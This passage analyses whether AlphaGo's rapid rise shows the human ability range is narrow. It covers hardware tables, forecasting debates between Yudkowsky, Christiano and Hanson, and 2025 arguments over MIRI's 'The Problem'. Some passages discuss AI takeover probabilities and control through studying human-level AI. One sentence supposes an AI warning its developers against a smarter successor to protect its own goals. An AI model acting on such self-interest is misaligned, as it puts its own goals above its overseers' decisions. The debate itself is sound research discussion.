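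Alexander had found the case for a narrow range "really convincing" and used Go to support it. In his 2017 essay on Slate Star Codex, he accepted that the history of Go and other fields suggested a wide range instead, and tried to explain why.

One idea was that brains evolved for other tasks and play chess very inefficiently. Alexander compared them to a powerful gaming computer that can run only Minecraft, so its owner has to build a calculator out of blocks in the game. A good chess player might have found a way to use more of the brain's power. But driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains evolved to do, and in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. Perhaps machines were far above humans at some parts of a task and far below at others. Alexander thought this was true, but he found it odd that the average so often fell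 within the human range.

He thought the best explanation was that the human range really is enormous. He imagined a scale with mice at 10, chimpanzees at 20, the village idiot at 50, the average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. An AI that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 would be gaining four points a year, and would need more than 37 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein, compared with five years on the scale in his FAQ.

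Alexander had only rough evidence for such a scale. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That spread is not much smaller than the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. Brain size is a crude guide to intelligence, and he used it only as a very weak check.

A wide human range would also be less reassuring than it sounds. Alexander reasoned that if evolution covered so great a distance from chimpanzees to Einstein so quickly, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design is in place. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He noted that AI in 2017 didn't fit this pattern, since building a better chess engine still took a lot of work, but he thought later AI might.

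## Whether AlphaGo's jump is a guide to general AI

AI can cross part of the human range quickly either because the distance is short or because AI is moving fast:

crossing time = distance / speed

The five months between AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol measure only how long it took to get from one player's level to the other's. A trend break, a result well above what the earlier rate of progress predicted, is a change in speed, so it can't show by itself that the human range is narrow. The two players are 2⅓ stones apart whether programs cover that distance in five months or in the 22 months it would take at their long-run average pace.

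If the range of human ability is narrow, AI should cross it quickly in most fields. If AlphaGo just improved quickly, we need to know why, and whether more general AI will do the same.

Some rapid progress can come simply from using more computing power. Miles Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, gave an example from Atari video games, scored so that 0% is random play and 100% is the performance of a professional game tester. He had predicted that the best median score across about fifty games would be between 300% and 500% by the end of 2017, and a system called Ape-X reached 434%. But Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best result he knew of with resources like those of 2016 was 223%.

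### Hardware and staff

Brundage had raised the same problem about AlphaGo in a blog post in early 2016, before the match with Lee. AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two working on its Go program. AlphaGo also ran on more hardware than any earlier Go program he could find. DeepMind had tested the October version on different numbers of graphics processors (GPUs) and ordinary processors (CPUs), with two seconds of thinking time per move.

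| GPUs | CPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | About 2,200 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

AlphaGo's Elo rating was about 300 points above those of Crazy Stone and Zen when it ran on one GPU, and nearly 1,270 points above them when it ran on 280. By this measure, the extra hardware accounted for about three quarters of the larger lead.

That overstates the importance of hardware, because the older programs couldn't have made use of it. Crazy Stone didn't use GPUs. Facebook's program, darkfmcts3, used up to 64 of them and ranked 5 dan on the KGS server, whereas AlphaGo with a single GPU was stronger than programs that DeepMind rated at 6 dan. The comparison is rough, since the two scales differ and Facebook's program had only 8 CPUs. Still, 64 GPUs were not enough to match AlphaGo without networks as good as DeepMind's.

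Hardware is an even weaker explanation for AlphaGo's 595-point gain between October and March. Brundage extended DeepMind's results to five minutes of thinking per move and got a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. But Lee's match allowed only about twice as much time as Fan's formal games, and doubling the thinking time can't explain much of the gain.

Brundage also suggested that humans may occupy "a fairly small band" of possible skill, which supports Yudkowsky's view. He reasoned that hardware alone had taken one program from amateur to professional strength. If DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, he wrote, better hardware might have taken the same program from amateur to superhuman in a single leap.

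The table doesn't support a narrow human range, at least if the range starts with a beginner. Going from 1 GPU to 280 added about 970 points, or four of the 38 stones between a beginner and the top. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget buys 280 times as much computing after about sixteen years. Hardware alone would therefore have moved programs through the human range slowly.

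Brundage's evidence from Atari is better. Programs were near human level only around 2014 and 2015, and by early 2016 their mean score was about six times a human tester's. But the tester was not the best player in the world, and programs still fell short of human level at some games. AI did not become superhuman at Montezuma's Revenge in 2017, though Brundage had given that a 70% chance.

### How large was the trend break?

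Whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend depends on whose forecast we use. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake humans in four years, which was about a year too early. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that, at the current rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, also expected it to take about that long. In early 2015 the game researcher Michael Bowling told Brundage it would take five years at most.

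Yamashita's success was partly luck, because programs improved more slowly after 2011 and a forecast made in 2014 would have given a later date. But other programs were improving faster again just before DeepMind's announcement. Darkfmcts3 had gained two or three grades in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen with neural networks briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend set by small teams with modest hardware. He thought it unclear whether AlphaGo was ahead of a trend adjusted for staff, data and hardware, because hardly anyone was calculating such trends.

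### Little money in Go

Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on the argument, raises the question of whether Go programs would have jumped like this if they had been worth a lot of money. Few people buy Go programs, and the Ing Foundation's prize of about US$1.6 million, the largest on offer in the 1990s, would not have paid a team of fifteen for long. A large company could therefore enter the field late and use far more people and processors than anyone had before. If strong Go programs had been worth billions, some company would probably have hired such a team years earlier, and progress would have been smoother.

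Nobody can rerun the history of Go to check, but Issawiki mentions a related experiment that AI Impacts proposed. Students who know only the AI methods of the 1970s or 1980s would use modern hardware to try to match modern results. This would help separate the contribution of hardware from that of ideas.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects fairly gradual progress, has made a more general version of this argument. He reasoned that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. Investors would therefore fund the intermediate steps, which they had little reason to do in Go.

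Yudkowsky rejected this in a written discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that AlphaGo contained very little new technology "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". In his view, an AI with 19 of the 20 ideas needed for a better one doesn't have to be 95% as capable. He said the same of businesses, since no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. In a nuclear reactor, his most extreme example, the chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing if each leads to 1.001.

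Yudkowsky is right that a small technical change can make a large difference to performance. But AlphaGo is a poor test of Christiano's argument, which is about money as well as ideas. AlphaGo's ideas were mostly incremental, but it had far more staff and hardware behind it than earlier Go programs. A better test would be a jump in a field where several companies had already been spending heavily for years, as they now are on general AI.

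We also don't know how sudden the improvement looked from inside DeepMind. Issawiki raises the questions of how many designs the company tried and how good the second-best one was. If DeepMind discarded a series of slightly weaker programs, progress may have been gradual, and outsiders may have seen a jump only because the company published only the final one.

### Yudkowsky's concession

By 2025 there was more direct evidence about general AI. An X user wrote that recent years had completely disproved the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein, and Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance". Readers on LessWrong then argued about what he had conceded, since the chart was also meant to show how far intelligence could go beyond Einstein's. Yudkowsky explained that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to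 apparent Einstein, but he did not retract anything about how far it could go beyond that.

It is harder to say how far off he had been, because the chart has no dates. In his debate with Hanson, he had defined a fast rise in AI as one that takes weeks or hours, not years or decades. That definition was about a sudden increase that would leave AI far ahead of everyone, so it isn't quite a forecast for ordinary research. But one LessWrong commenter who used to work at MIRI remembered an expectation that it would take days, weeks or months to get from an AI that could do almost no intellectual work to one that could overpower humanity.

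Yudkowsky pointed out in his defence that the distance was about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

General AI has spent five of its 75 years crossing the human range, a much smaller share than Go programs did. On Grace's dates, Go programs spent at least 30 of their first 49 years, or 61%, between beginner and superhuman. But general AI's crossing was incomplete, since it had not reached Einstein's level by 2025. The share is also of little use to anyone planning for the next few years, because five years is long enough to pass laws or finish a research programme, even if it is short compared with 75.

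Other defenders of the chart blamed the way developers train language models, which first learn to predict text written by people. A model soon reaches roughly ordinary competence because plenty of ordinary writing is available. Geniuses have written far less, and researchers then have to find improvements one at a time. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play with a single method, and on this view a future general AI might do the same.

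One objection is that measured progress didn't slow down after developers began to rely on other kinds of training. The length of the tasks that models could complete kept growing at least as fast. AlphaGo is also a problem for this defence, because DeepMind first trained it to copy human moves and it still passed from Fan's level to Lee's within months. It could keep improving because every game of Go has a winner, so the program could learn from the results once there were no better humans to copy. If this explanation is right, language models should cross the human range fastest in subjects where a computer can check the answer.

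Another defence separates intelligence from knowledge. Language models have read far more than any person, which may make up for learning slowly. They would then pass through the human range gradually as they gained knowledge, while a small gain in intelligence could still have a large effect. People do learn from much less data, but if every slow crossing of that range is put down to knowledge, no result could show that the chart was wrong.

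### The dispute over "The Problem"

The same disagreement came up in 2025 over *The Problem*, in which MIRI wrote that as soon as AI can do something at all, "or very soon afterwards", it vastly outstrips any human. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied on LessWrong that this was false for Go, chess, mathematics, essays, code and recognising dogs in pictures. He wrote that the claim becomes mostly true for Go only if playing "at all" means beating one of the top 1,000 professionals, which he called "very cherry-picked".

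A defender of the essay conceded that the sentence was hyperbolic, and gave dates that support Greenblatt: about eight years for Go, starting with the programs of 2009, and about forty for chess. But the defender thought the underlying point was sound and important. Many people assume that skilled humans are close to the limit of what is possible, so they underestimate the danger.

The defender also described how gradual progress can have sudden effects. Suppose a company needs to sort photographs with an error rate below 10%. A program with a 12% error rate is no use, but one with a 9% rate can replace people at once, because it is faster and cheaper. This explains well how AI takes over a task, but the explanation depends mostly on cost and doesn't show that the range of human ability is narrow.

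The defender suggested writing instead that "within just a handful of years" of AI matching professionals, people usually can't compete. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, objected that those years change the argument about risk, because the public would have a clear warning and researchers could study AI of roughly human ability. They could look for dangerous behaviour and use the AI for safety research or to guard against stronger systems. Shlegeris thought three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely, although he still put the overall chance at about 35%.

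*Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), a blog post, makes a political version of this objection. It agrees that there is no ceiling at human level, but expects halting AI development to become easier as AI approaches that level, because many voters and politicians still think AI is mostly hype. It gives a probability of about 85% that an AI will be able to convince most voters that AI is a bigger concern than nuclear weapons before any AI can conquer the world. It also suggests that an AI about as capable as Elon Musk might warn its developers against building a smarter one, out of fear for its own goals.

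Yudkowsky replied to Shlegeris that the main problem remains even if AI crosses the human range more slowly. He compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However slowly it grows, people can practise only while it is too small to burn the city down, and what they learn has to work the first time once it is big enough. Shlegeris answered that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so Yudkowsky needed to explain why this change of conditions would make safety methods fail.

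A long crossing of the human range is therefore good news only if lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger AI, and AlphaGo's results are not evidence of whether they do.

### Mathematics and uneven abilities

Mathematics is a better test than Go because it is much broader and language models learned it alongside many other subjects. In July 2025, two systems based on language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students from each country. Yudkowsky won a bet with Christiano on this result.

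Yudkowsky's earliest date for AI reaching the level of the village idiot is the release of GPT-4o, only about fourteen months before AI achieved a gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad. But an olympiad medallist is far from the best mathematician alive, so a gold medal doesn't mark the top of the human range. Yudkowsky's critics could also reasonably start counting from earlier, weaker models that could already do some school mathematics.

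Fourteen months is short compared with the thirty years in Go, but much longer than the month in Alexander's example of a sudden takeoff, where an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. The shorter time doesn't show that the range of human ability is narrow, because companies were spending far more on AI in these years than anyone had ever spent on Go.

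Progress in one subject is also a poor guide to progress in others. One LessWrong commenter wrote in 2025 that language models were still well below the village idiot in many important ways but already far above Einstein in others. MIRI likewise expected weak AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", but expected strong ones to fall well outside the human range.

This unevenness makes a single crossing time for general AI hard to define. Suppose that AI overtakes the best human at each skill on a different date. It will then be ahead of everyone at some skills and behind at others for

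mixed period = date of the last overtaking − date of the first

This period can last for decades even if AI crosses the human range in each skill within months. For AI as a whole it began no later than 1997, when the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and it hasn't ended.

Hanson similarly objected to the argument from AlphaGo because Go is a narrow technology, and a jump in one narrow technology doesn't imply a jump in something like running a city, which requires many skills at once. Yudkowsky answers that humans gained many abilities over chimpanzees from fairly few genetic changes. One improvement to AI might likewise raise many skills together, and the mixed period would then end abruptly.
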